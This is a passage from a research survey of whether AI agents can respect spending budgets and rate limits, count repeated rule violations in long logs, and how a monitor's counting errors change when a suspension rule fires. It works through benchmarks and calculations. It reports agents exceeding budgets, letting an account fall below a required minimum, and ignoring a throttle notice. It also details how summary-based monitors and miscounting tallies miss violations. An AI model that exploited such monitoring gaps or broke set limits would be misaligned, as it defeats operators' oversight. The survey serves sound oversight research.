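Wu and colleagues measured how much a search improved each answer, and found that even within the budget, models often searched where it made no difference and skipped questions where it would have helped. They also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it needed help, and used the predictions to decide which questions got a tool. On multiplication problems, when Qwen3-30B-A3B could use a calculator for 40 per cent of the questions, this raised its accuracy from 66 to 82 per cent. For web searches, the gains were usually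 a few points or none. The comparison favours the classifier because it ranked all the questions before allocating any tool calls, while the model had to decide on them one at a time.

### Shopping and running a business

When the budget is money, the agent also has to interpret what the limit means. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) asks agents to fill shopping baskets using coupons. Across 22 configurations of models and settings, 85 per cent of answers kept to a maximum price and 87 per cent fell within a stated range. When the customer asked to spend "around" an amount, only 49 per cent came close enough. The agents usually spent too little, apparently because they treated the amount as a maximum. The 15 per cent of answers that exceeded a stated maximum could reflect wrong addition, a misread coupon or disregard for the limit, and the totals don't show which.

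Long business simulations usually keep accounts for the agent, so they don't test whether it can keep a running total unaided. In *OutfitterBench*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each run an outdoor-equipment rental shop for 200 simulated days. The model started each day in a fresh session with no memory of the day before except its notes and the shop's records, and it could look up its finances at any time. A ceiling limited the total purchase cost of the equipment it owned or had on order, but the model never had to reconstruct that sum from memory.

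Several models still did worse than a simple set of fixed rules, and only the best one beat the rules in both simulated seasons. Huang and colleagues trace the losses to conflicting decisions. Although they had the right figures, some models repeatedly scheduled equipment without leaving time for cleaning, and others rented out gear that an earlier booking would need.

Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, found a related failure in tasks based on the work of a payments company. Some tasks require an account to keep a minimum balance throughout. In one example, an account holds 60 dollars and must never fall below 20. An agent that pays a 60-dollar bill breaks the rule, even if a refund later brings the balance back above 20. In four runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash achieved the goal and finished with enough money in the account, but let the balance fall below the minimum along the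 way. Checking only the final balance would have missed all four breaches. Zhao and colleagues caught them because their software checked the balance after every relevant transaction.

None of these experiments removed the ledger to see what total the agent would report. The closest evidence is still Sinha and colleagues' test of running sums. A purchasing agent has a harder task, because its payments are scattered among searches, error messages and other work, and a summary may have replaced the records of early payments.

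These studies also don't measure whether agents' errors about how much they have used grow with the size of the budget. *BAGEN* used one token limit for Sokoban and one for Search-R1. Liu and colleagues compared budgets of 10, 30 and 100 calls, but recorded how many calls the agents made, not how many they thought they had made. Wu and colleagues varied the number of searches the budget allowed from a handful to 500, but supplied the correct count every time. An agent that exceeds every budget by 5 per cent may be undercounting by a fixed proportion, or it may know the exact total and ignore the limit.

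## Can a model respect a limit per minute?

Unlike the tally for a budget, which only goes up, the tally for a rate limit also goes down as old events expire, so an agent has to track time as well as count events.

### Fixed window, sliding window and token bucket

"Five calls a minute" has several meanings. The count can reset at the start of each clock minute (a fixed window) or always cover the last sixty seconds (a sliding window).

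A token bucket works with a store of permits (called tokens, though they have nothing to do with tokens of text). Each call uses one permit, and new permits arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket holds five permits and gains one every 12 seconds, then t seconds after a call

permits = min(5, permits left after the call + t/12).

Suppose an agent has been idle for some time, makes five calls at second 59 and wants to make five more at second 61:

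| Rule | Calls allowed at second 61 | When the agent can make the other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 5 | No wait |
| Sliding window | 0 | All five at second 119 |
| Token bucket | 0 | One at second 71, then one every 12 seconds |

The token bucket prevents the burst that the fixed window allows, but it is looser than the sliding window. An agent that starts with a full bucket can make five calls at once and four more over the next 48 seconds, which is nine calls in less than a minute. If an instruction doesn't specify which rule applies, the sliding window is the safest reading, because any series of calls that satisfies it also satisfies the other two.

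### Ways to avoid counting or timing

If the agent's context shows a number and a time for every call, the sliding window requires no counting. Call number k is allowed if

time of call k − time of call (k − 5) ≥ 60 seconds.

Before call 48, for example, the agent looks up the time of call 43 and subtracts.

An agent can also wait 12 seconds before every call, which removes the need to count. Or it can make five calls, wait a full minute and repeat, which requires counting only to five. Both methods can take longer than necessary, and both require a way to wait. Many agents can run a "sleep" command, which uses the computer's clock to pause for a given number of seconds. But if several agents share one limit, their combined calls can exceed it even when each agent follows the method correctly. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program for such cases that applies a sliding window to the agents'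 requests.

Without a clock or a sleep command, the agent has to estimate how much time has passed. If its estimates are f times too high, it will think a minute has passed after 60/f seconds and make 5f calls a minute instead of 5. Estimates that are too low only make it slower than it needs to be.

### Judging time without a clock

A model's activations don't mark the passing of seconds, but the length of a text gives some indication of how long it took to write. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. They told the models that a single model had written both answers at a constant speed. The models were right 67 to 92 per cent of the time, and timestamps improved the results of five of the six. When the timestamps were misleading, giving the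 longer answer the shorter time, the two smallest models were right only 27 and 48 per cent of the time. The two reasoning models were still right at least 98 per cent of the time.

Text length is a poor guide to elapsed time for an agent that uses tools. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that waiting for tools adds time, so elapsed time is no longer proportional to the number of tokens generated. A search that returns one line might take a tenth of a second or half a minute.

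In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times. GPT-5 also seemed to judge duration by apparent difficulty. In 11 pairs of tasks where the task labelled harder took less time, it correctly identified the slower task only twice.

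Respecting a rate limit depends more on knowing how much time has already passed. When Garikaparthi asked for estimates after the work was done, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. An agent that overestimated the time between calls as badly as GPT-4o would make about 26 calls a minute under a limit of five. But on longer tasks with tools, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes, so dividing all its estimates by a fixed number would not correct them.

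Newer agents estimate how long a task took much more accurately when they have some record of the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each in its maker's own agent software, could estimate the duration of 23 finished tasks. In the original sessions, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. With timestamps and other clues to time removed from the transcripts, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Excluding those questions, the three agents' typical errors were between 1.4 and 2.0.

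These results suggest that the agents work out elapsed time from records rather than sensing it. Many searched their own transcripts for clock readings, and their estimates became almost exact when a tool reported the elapsed time.

### Using the time once it is known

An agent can have the time in its context and not use it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset built from 1,864 conversations in which an agent has already looked something up. After a gap of varying length, the user asks a question that depends on that information. The agent can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again, and human annotators judged which was better. For a share price, even a short gap can justify a new call, while a published regulation rarely needs one.

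Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models on the 3,016 cases where the annotators clearly agreed. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for cases that need a new call and one for cases that don't, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best model scored just above 55 per cent without timestamps, and no model scored above 65 per cent with timestamps on every message. Giving the models the length of the gap directly hardly helped, so subtracting one time from another was not the main difficulty. Fewer than 4 per cent of the written reasoning texts from six Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp.

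TicToc also tests whether models agree with people about how quickly information goes out of date, which doesn't matter for a rate limit, so its scores don't measure how well a model can tell whether a minute has passed. Its models are also older than those in *AgentTime*. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect, but detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3. Training on the human judgements greatly improved the small open models that Cheng and colleagues tried.

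*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the elapsed time without writing it in the prompt. The researchers converted the number of seconds into 31 features and used these to adjust the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original ones fixed. The model read a description of a situation, such as a saved file that expires after an hour, and chose one of four actions. It was right 93 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent when the researchers set the elapsed time to zero. When they supplied the time from a different question, the model usually chose the action that suited the wrong time, so it was clearly using the time it was given.

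Ordinary timestamps worked even better after training. A version of the model trained to read the timestamp in the prompt was right in 99 per cent of cases, while the untrained model scored 37 per cent with or without a timestamp.

One set of questions in *ChronoState* resembles a rate limit. A quota has run out, and the model has to decide whether enough time has passed for it to reset. This requires comparing two durations, but not counting calls or keeping time. During training, the model saw quotas only in combination with other conditions, such as deadlines. On questions about a quota alone, it was right 51 per cent of the time, and it often waited when the quota had already reset. Siavoshian and colleagues themselves consider ordinary code more reliable for simple quota checks.

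*AgentTime* also tested whether agents that can check a clock act on the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the three agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a set period, usually between about a minute and several hours. Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, Sol in 39 per cent and Fable in 4 per cent. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer on the same task, but Fable worked only 1.9 times longer.

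Fable often checked the clock too late. In one run with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before its first check, then started counting the 75 seconds from that check. An agent that checked its call rate this late would detect a breach only after committing it. Some agents can wait, however: in 14 of 158 Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. Sleeping wasted working time in those runs, but it would be the right way to stay within a rate limit.

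### Do timing errors grow in proportion to duration?

The psychologist John Gibbon formalised scalar variability in 1977 to describe how animals time intervals. In animal experiments, the standard deviation of response times is about 15 per cent of the interval, according to *Adaptive Drift-Diffusion Process to Learn Time Intervals* (2011).

An agent with this kind of noise could leave a safety margin. If it had to wait 60 seconds and aimed for 86, its standard deviation would be about 13 seconds and it would be early only about 2 per cent of the time. For a ten-minute window, it would have to aim for about 860 seconds, so the margin is 43 per cent of the window in both cases. If the noise were the same size at every duration, the margin would be a smaller share of longer windows.

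No study appears to have measured whether a language model's timing errors grow in this way. The best evidence for it in artificial agents comes from *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), which studied a much simpler system. When a trained network reproduced intervals, the spread of its attempts grew slightly more slowly than the interval, which is close to scalar variability. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) trained other small networks to collect soup from a simulated oven after a hidden cooking time. Networks with enough memory learned the task, but Pednekar and colleagues found no quantitative evidence that they timed the cooking as people do.

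Studies of language models have looked mainly at durations that the models read about. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) gave seven models descriptions of situations with time horizons from one day to 500 years. Positions along the direction that separated short horizons from long ones followed the logarithm of the duration, with an average R² above 0.90 in every model. This result doesn't measure how accurately the models can time anything.

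As with numbers, such spacing doesn't guarantee that a model can compare two durations. Llama and Mistral also have this spacing, but in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* they picked the longer of two durations only 48 and 47 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The durations were in mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed to convert them. Cacioli had planned a version with all durations in seconds in case of such a result, but did not run it.

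The runs in *AgentTime* offer limited evidence on whether timing errors grow in proportion to duration. Each agent did each task only once at each requested duration, so the runs don't show how much its timing varies. Astra ran more than 5 per cent over on 167 of the 222 shortest requests but on only 59 of the 444 longer ones. If its errors grew in proportion to duration, a pattern called scalar noise, it would miss a 5 per cent margin equally often at every duration. Astra's overruns look more like a roughly fixed delay, such as the time needed to finish a last step, which is a smaller share of a long run. Astra could check a clock, so these results are weak evidence of how it would judge time without one.

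Fable usually worked too long when asked to work for a short time and stopped too early when asked to work for a long time. This resembles another finding about human timing, Vierordt's law, which says that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko offer a simpler explanation, that Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever length of time the user requests.

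### Telling an agent to slow down

No published study appears to have given agents a numerical rate limit purely as an instruction and counted how often they broke it. The closest experiment is in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), where five models had to check the free disk space on a server. In some trials, the server's login message included a "throttle" notice, meaning an agent may continue but should limit its rate. No agent mentioned pacing itself, and each model's average number of commands was within 0.15 of its average without a notice.

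This is weak evidence that agents ignore rate limits. The notice didn't specify a number of calls per minute. One command was also usually enough to complete the task, and an agent that makes only one call cannot slow down.

A proper test would need a task with many more calls than the limit allows at once. Suppose an agent has to look up 50 records under a sliding limit of five calls a minute, using a tool that answers within a second. It could finish in about a minute if it ignored the limit, but the fastest run that obeys it would make ten bursts of five calls and take just over nine minutes. A program would record the time of every call without blocking any. With a limit of N calls in W seconds, call k is a violation if it comes less than W seconds after call k − N.

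The researchers would vary the limit, perhaps from 1 to 100 calls, and the window, from ten seconds to ten minutes. In some runs the agent would have no information about time, in others a timestamp on every tool result, and in others a clock it had to check itself. The delay before each result should also vary, so that the agent can't estimate elapsed time from the amount of text. Some runs should include a sleep command, because otherwise the agent can delay a call only by writing more text or using other tools.

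The score should include the total time taken as well as the number of violations, since an agent that waited an hour between calls would never break the limit but would be too slow to be useful. Runs without a limit would show how fast each agent normally works. An agent that normally makes three calls a minute would stay under a limit of five even if it ignored the limit.

If adding timestamps removes most of the violations, the agent was mostly breaking the limit because it couldn't tell the time. If violations remain only at high limits, and numbering the calls removes them, the agent was probably miscounting. If an agent has timestamps and a sleep command but still breaks a limit of one call a minute, it is failing to apply the rule.

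To test for scalar variability, the researchers could remove all clues to the time and ask the agent to signal when it thought the window had passed. They could repeat this many times for each window length and plot the spread of the actual waiting times against their average, as in the slope test for counts.

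## Can a model tally repeated violations in a long record?

Suppose a reviewer gives a language model a day's log from the purchasing agent and asks how many times the agent broke the rule against sending customers' details outside the company. The model has to recognise each violation, avoid counting the same one twice, and add them up. A wrong total alone doesn't show which step failed.

A tester can find out why a count is wrong by asking the model to list the entry number of each violation as well as give the total. If the list includes harmless entries or leaves out violations, the model made recognition errors. If it includes two entries for the same event, the model double-counted. If the stated total differs from the length of the list, the model added wrong. But the main published tests require only the final answer.

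### When are two entries one violation?

If a connection drops and the software resends an agent's message containing a customer's address, the log has two entries for what is arguably one violation. If the agent sends the same message again the next day, most people would count two. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples from insurance. A system may count one loss twice because it appears under two claim numbers, or miss a person's total because it is spread over several accounts.

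Removing duplicates can also go too far. Kurady and colleagues describe a hypothetical insurer that must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines. The first step finds four. Later steps treat two addresses as the same property, a loss as already on file, and a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Each decision is defensible, but the final tally is one, so nobody escalates the case. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often this happens.

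The proposed remedy is to recount from the original records using the rule's own definitions. This works only if the earlier steps mark excluded items instead of deleting them. A language model doing the recount may also repeat the earlier model's judgements.

Splitting a long record into pieces can also cause double counting, because two readers may each count an entry that crosses the boundary. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a model to assign each entry to the piece where it starts.

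### Wrong totals from perfect addition

Suppose a log contains 10,000 actions, 20 of which are violations. A detector catches 80 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other actions. The average number of flags is

0.8 × 20 + 0.005 × 9,980 = 16 + 49.9 = 65.9.

Even if a program adds up these flags without error, the total will be more than three times the true number of violations. About 50 of the 66 flags are false, because harmless actions are so much more common than violations. A log of 10,000 harmless actions would also produce about 50 flags.

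Even when the counting is perfect, detection errors can produce the kind of scatter that Weber's law predicts. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the record's length, from about 7 flags for 10,000 actions to 23 for 100,000 with the same share of violations. But the false-flag rate may differ between logs, for example because some users' ordinary work looks more suspicious. If that rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the total's standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the record's length, from about 12 flags to 102.

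An operator who knows the detector's error rates can correct the total. Let n be the number of actions, v the number of violations, s the share of violations caught and f the share of harmless actions flagged. The expected number of flags is F = sv + f(n − v), which gives

v = (F − fn) / (s − f).

For 65.9 flags, this gives (65.9 − 50) / 0.795, or 20. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

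The correction gives 20 only on average. If mistakes are independent, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 9, and a log with 45 flags would give an estimate of −6. Small errors in the assumed false-flag rate also change the estimate substantially. With 65.9 flags, an assumed rate of 0.4 per cent gives about 33 violations, and 0.6 per cent gives about 7. Reviewers would have to check about 5,000 harmless actions to measure this rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

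An operator also can't use the correction to find which user is over a limit, because it subtracts the expected number of false flags without identifying which flags are false. Suppose the 10,000 actions come from 100 users with 100 actions each, and one user has three flags. The formula gives 3.1 violations for that user, but the user may have committed three violations, four with one missed, or none. A user who has done nothing wrong will get three or more flags about 1.4 per cent of the time, so 100 such users will typically include one or two with that many flags.

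To find out, someone has to read the flagged actions. Reading all 66 would remove the 50 false flags and leave 16 real violations. Dividing 16 by 0.8 would again give an estimate of 20 violations, but nobody would know who committed the four that the detector missed.

### Labelling every line and adding up the labels

In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested recognition and addition together. They built long documents from short texts that are easy to classify, such as text messages that are either spam or not. Each line carries a date and a user number but no label. Models are given questions such as how many messages are spam, which user sent the most spam, or whether spam was more common before a certain date. To answer many of them, a model has to label every line and then combine the labels. A document of 8,000 tokens holds roughly 130 text messages, and one of 128,000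 tokens holds roughly 2,100.

Answers that are labels, dates or users have to be exactly right. Numerical answers earn partial credit:

score = 0.75^|error|.

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, one that is off by five scores 0.24, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06. These are the average scores, out of 100, for four models:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
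| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 61 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 35 | 23 |

Partial credit on numerical questions depends on the absolute error, so the scores exaggerate the decline. A counter whose errors have a standard deviation of 1% of the true count (a Weber fraction of 0.01) would score about 0.8 when the true count is 100 and 0.17 when it is 1,600, although its relative accuracy is the same. The falling scores therefore don't show that errors grow faster than the count.

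Some of the lost points come from questions the models never answered. In documents of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 per cent of the questions and often described the task as impossible. It answered 53 per cent of those it attempted correctly. GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and answered 45 per cent of those correctly. Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45 per cent of the questions at that length because it reached its output limit while still reasoning. An operator would notice a missing total but might not notice a wrong one.

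To see whether labelling was the problem, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the same documents with the correct label on every line. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger in longer documents. They conclude that the main difficulty is finding the relevant lines and combining them.

This conclusion may not hold for violations, partly because the researchers chose texts that are easy to label and removed any line that two weaker models both got wrong. Labelling errors also cancel out when the labels are about equally common. If 1,000 of 2,000 messages are spam and a model mislabels 0.5 per cent of each kind, it misses five spam messages and wrongly counts five others, so the total is still right. With 20 violations among 10,000 actions, the same error rate adds about 50 false violations to the total.

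A second part of the benchmark uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many times a character rolled the dice. The model has to decide what counts as one event. In one scene, a player rolls, the group notices a mistake about the rules, and the player rolls again. The two rolls count as one in the answer key. GPT-5's score fell from 59 for one episode (about 55,000 tokens) to 37 for three. Bertsch and colleagues do not report how many of the errors came from double counting.

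### Results for 2026 models

Newer models do better on these tasks but still lose accuracy in long documents. Sandlund generated new Oolong questions and gave GPT-5.4 the full documents. Its score fell from 72 at 10,000 tokens to 48 at 320,000. With only 30 questions at each length, differences of a few points mean little. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 questions with documents of 128,000 tokens. Reading the document directly, it scored 64 per cent, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro in the original study.

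*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) also found that longer contexts weaken the ability to combine information more than they weaken other skills. One Qwen model's accuracy on questions that draw on several documents fell from 93 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 61 per cent at 200,000.

Tools raise scores considerably. When GPT-5.6 Sol could use command-line programs on the document, in a setup called mini-swe-agent, its Oolong score rose from 64 to 86 per cent and the average cost per question fell from 69 to 22 cents. Three other setups scored between 70 and 78 per cent. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that, on documents of up to 4 million tokens, a coding agent using GPT-5 scored 72 per cent, compared with 59 per cent when GPT-5 read the full text.

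Another task in Pham and colleagues' study is closer to searching a log for violations. A collection of 700 memos contains 15 that contradict facts established elsewhere, and the model must name those 15 and no others. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts when it read the memos directly. With mini-swe-agent, it collected the statements in a table, used a script to check them against one another, and succeeded every time. But a setup that often reread the memos succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and one that searched for similar passages succeeded in 6 per cent. The tools helped when the model used them to build a complete record that a program could check.

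An operator can also divide a long log among several copies of a model. Sandlund trained a small Qwen model to do this, with each copy handling no more than 8,000 tokens. The copies label their own parts and pass their tallies to other copies, which add them up. On documents of 40,000 tokens or more, this system scored about as well as GPT-5.4 did with the full document. Its score on counting questions was low at every length, falling only slightly from 45 to 40 per cent as documents grew. Sandlund reports that errors in labelling and in merging the tallies compound in longer documents. Delegation did not work well without such training. Claude Opus 4.6 created so many copies of itself that a test of 100 questions cost more than 300 dollars, and it still counted too many items.

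### Targets among distractors

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* had six open-weight models count one symbol in a mixed row. When they had to answer immediately, they were right only 10 to 48 per cent of the time, even though recognizing the symbol should be very easy.

The models probably had trouble adding up the targets while ignoring everything between them, or turning the result into an answer. They are unlikely to have often mistaken one symbol for another. A probe trained on the mixed rows came within one of the true count in 43 to 86 per cent of trials. For four of the six models, the probe was this close 12 to 55 percentage points more often than the model's own answers were. But it gave the exact count in only 19 to 29 per cent of trials. Reading a monitor's activations in this way might show that violations were becoming more frequent, but it would be too inaccurate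 to identify the third violation.

These models could not write anything down. When a model reviews a log, listing the violations before counting them should help, as it did with Shan and colleagues' hidden records.

### Acting at the third violation

No published study appears to have tested whether a model told to escalate after a set number of breaches does so at the right one. The closest work is *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), which tests models as auditors of rules that extend over time, such as a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. The models became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart, and as rules and event types were added.

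Alamdari and colleagues therefore have a language model label what happens at each step and a program apply the rule to the labels. Even small models used this way matched or outperformed leading models that judged the whole record by themselves.

The program works with rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A rule about the third violation would fit this scheme. If v means that a violation occurs at the current step, ◇ means "now or later" and ○ means "at the next step", then

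◇(v ∧ ○◇(v ∧ ○◇v))

is true of any record with violations at three or more steps. As the program reads the record, it replaces the formula with whatever remains to be satisfied. After the first violation, the remaining formula requires two more, so the formula works as a countdown. A rule about the twentieth violation would need twenty nested layers, and an ordinary counter would be simpler.

Rates are harder to express. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, points out that the standard logic has no way to aggregate numbers. For example, a limit on the false-alarm rate over a moving window needs either a special encoding or a richer language with arithmetic.

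The program depends on the labels, whatever language the rule is in. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied violations that an agent can't recognise from what it can see, because compliance depends on hidden facts such as an earlier event in the session. They reviewed 600 records of agents' runs by hand and changed 32 of the original labels, or 5.3 per cent. A test of violation counting needs a similar review, because a model's count that differs from a faulty answer key may be correct.

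### What summaries do to counts

Some misuse is visible only when many requests are considered together. A request to click a button on a website may be part of an ordinary software test, but thousands of such requests may belong to a click farm, which generates false clicks on advertisements. Anthropic needed a way to find such patterns after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in 2024. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes its method.

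A model first summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on how that person uses the system. The report describes possible harms and cites representative interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

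This method is meant for finding patterns and is much less suited to exact counts. A summary that mentions "repeated attempts" to create fake accounts gives the reviewer good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether there were three attempts or thirty. The final report cites only representative interactions, so nobody can recover the total from its citations. If the report does state a number, the model had to add it up across hundreds of summaries, much as in the Oolong tests.

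Good summaries can still omit violations. Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 98 per cent of the summaries sufficiently complete. If a user has committed 20 violations, each in a separate interaction, and summaries fail independently, the chance that all 20 summaries are sufficiently complete is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. This is a rough estimate because the raters judged whether a summary covered the important points, so a summary could pass while omitting a minor violation.

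Summaries are especially likely to lose rare but recurring events. If each summary covers a day and mentions only what stood out, a small violation that happens once a day may appear in none of them. Sandlund's system had a similar problem finding the most common words in a long list. It discarded information when it combined results from different parts of the list, and its score fell from 100 per cent at 10,000 tokens to 18 per cent at 320,000, as filler words reduced the common words' share of the list.

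A summary can preserve a count if it lists the entry number of every suspected violation, however minor. Software can then merge the lists, remove duplicates and count what remains. A reviewer can look up each entry in the original log.

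## What happens to a limit when the tally is wrong, and does an external counter fix it?

Suppose the company that runs the purchasing agent decides to suspend it at 20 violations, and a monitor keeps the tally. If the tally is wrong, the suspension can come too early, too late or never.

### Scalar noise and a limit of 20

Assume that the monitor recognises every violation, but that its estimate of the total has scalar noise with w = 0.15. After n violations, the estimates follow a bell curve with a mean of n and a standard deviation of 0.15n. The company suspends the agent if an estimate is 20 or more, so the chance that a single check triggers the rule is

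pₙ = Φ((n − 20) / 0.15n),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This gives 0.12 after 17 violations, 0.50 after 20, 0.81 after 23 and 0.99 after 30.

A monitor that makes a new estimate after every violation has many chances to trigger the rule. If its errors are independent, the agent reaches its 20th violation only if every earlier estimate stays below 20. For the checks after violations 15 to 19, the chance of this is

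0.987 × 0.952 × 0.880 × 0.771 × 0.637 ≈ 0.41.

The company suspends the agent before its 20th violation about 60 per cent of the time, and checks before the 15th violation hardly change that figure. The estimates are right on average, but a single high one suspends the agent, and low ones don't offset it. Checking more often makes early suspension more likely. If the monitor makes ten estimates between the 17th and 18th violations, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one reaches 20.

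Errors may also persist from one check to the next. If the monitor's count is too high or too low by the same proportion throughout a run, repeated checks give the rule no extra chances to fire early. It fires early only if the monitor overcounts by more than about 5 per cent, which happens in 36 per cent of runs. But the rule fires late in half of all runs, and in 9 per cent the agent is still working after 25 violations, which would almost never happen if the errors were independent.

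Real monitors probably fall between these two cases. A monitor rereads nearly the same log each time, so the same confusing entry may mislead it again. But in Dai and Fan's scans of identical letters, most models counted correctly again at some length after their first wrong answer, so an error in one count doesn't always carry over to later ones.

The company could wait for two consecutive estimates of 20 or more. If the errors are independent, this cuts early suspensions from 60 to 11 per cent of runs, but it raises late ones from 20 to 76 per cent.

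### The other error profiles

Slips in a running tally do less damage. If the monitor counts 5 per cent of violations twice and misses another 5 per cent, the rule fires on exactly the 20th violation in only 31 per cent of runs, but between the 17th and the 23rd in more than 98 per cent.

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of violations and raises no false flags never reaches a limit of 20 flags early. It reaches the limit after an average of 20 / 0.8 = 25 violations, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

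A monitor's counting capacity matters only if it is lower than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20, and the monitor counts correctly up to 10 and then picks a number from 11 to 30 at random. Eleven of these 20 numbers are 20 or more, so the rule usually fires at the 11th or 12th violation. If the monitor instead answers "10" for every longer list, the rule never fires. If it undercounts by ten, a common mistake of Gemma 4 26B, the rule fires at the 30th violation.

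A monitor that favours certain numbers can be just as misleading. Suppose it always reports whichever of 10, 20, 50 and 100 is nearest to the true count. A rule with a limit of 20 would then trigger at the 16th violation every time. If the company raised the limit to 21, the rule would not trigger until the 36th violation, the first count closer to 50 than to 20.

These are the results for each monitor, with rounded percentages:

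| Monitor | Fires before the 20th | On the 20th | After the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar noise, new error at each check | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Scalar noise, same error throughout | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Independent slips | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| Catches 80% of violations | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Capacity of 10, then random guesses | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Capacity of 10, then always "10" | 0% | 0% | never fires |
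| Nearest of 10, 20, 50 and 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

### When a safety margin helps

A company that mainly wants to avoid late suspensions can lower the threshold. If scalar errors persist throughout a run, a threshold of 15 makes the rule fire by the 20th violation 95 per cent of the time, but about 5 per cent of runs end at the 12th violation or earlier. The margin must grow with the limit, so the same protection for a limit of 1,000 requires a threshold of about 750. If slips are independent, a threshold of 18 is enough for a limit of 20, and about 983 is enough for a limit of 1,000.

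If the company knows the detection rate, it can also use a margin to allow for missed violations. With 80 per cent detection, a threshold of 16 flags puts the average suspension at the 20th violation, but 37 per cent of suspensions come after that. A threshold of 13 flags lowers that share to 3 per cent and moves the average suspension to about the 16th violation.

Margins do little for the other profiles, because their wrong answers can be far from the true total. For the monitor that favours 10, 20, 50 and 100, every threshold from 11 to 20 fires at the 16th violation. If a monitor has a capacity, a threshold is safe only if it is within that capacity, and the company has to measure the capacity on its own kind of log.

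### Sixty-three cases of overspending

An external counter removes addition errors, but agents still overspend when software controls the money. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents from public bug reports about software for building agents.

Khan selected projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs. Khan then searched their reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 reports from 21 projects. These included the 63 incidents, 28 cases where developers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases.

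These reports can't show how common overspending is, because Khan selected projects and reports that mentioned it, and nobody knows how many runs stayed within budget. As a check, Khan also examined 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found relevant reports in 12. This suggests the problem extends beyond the original sample, but the result is a share of projects, not of runs, and only one person classified the reports.

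Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts after a failure | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Ever-longer context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget control | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

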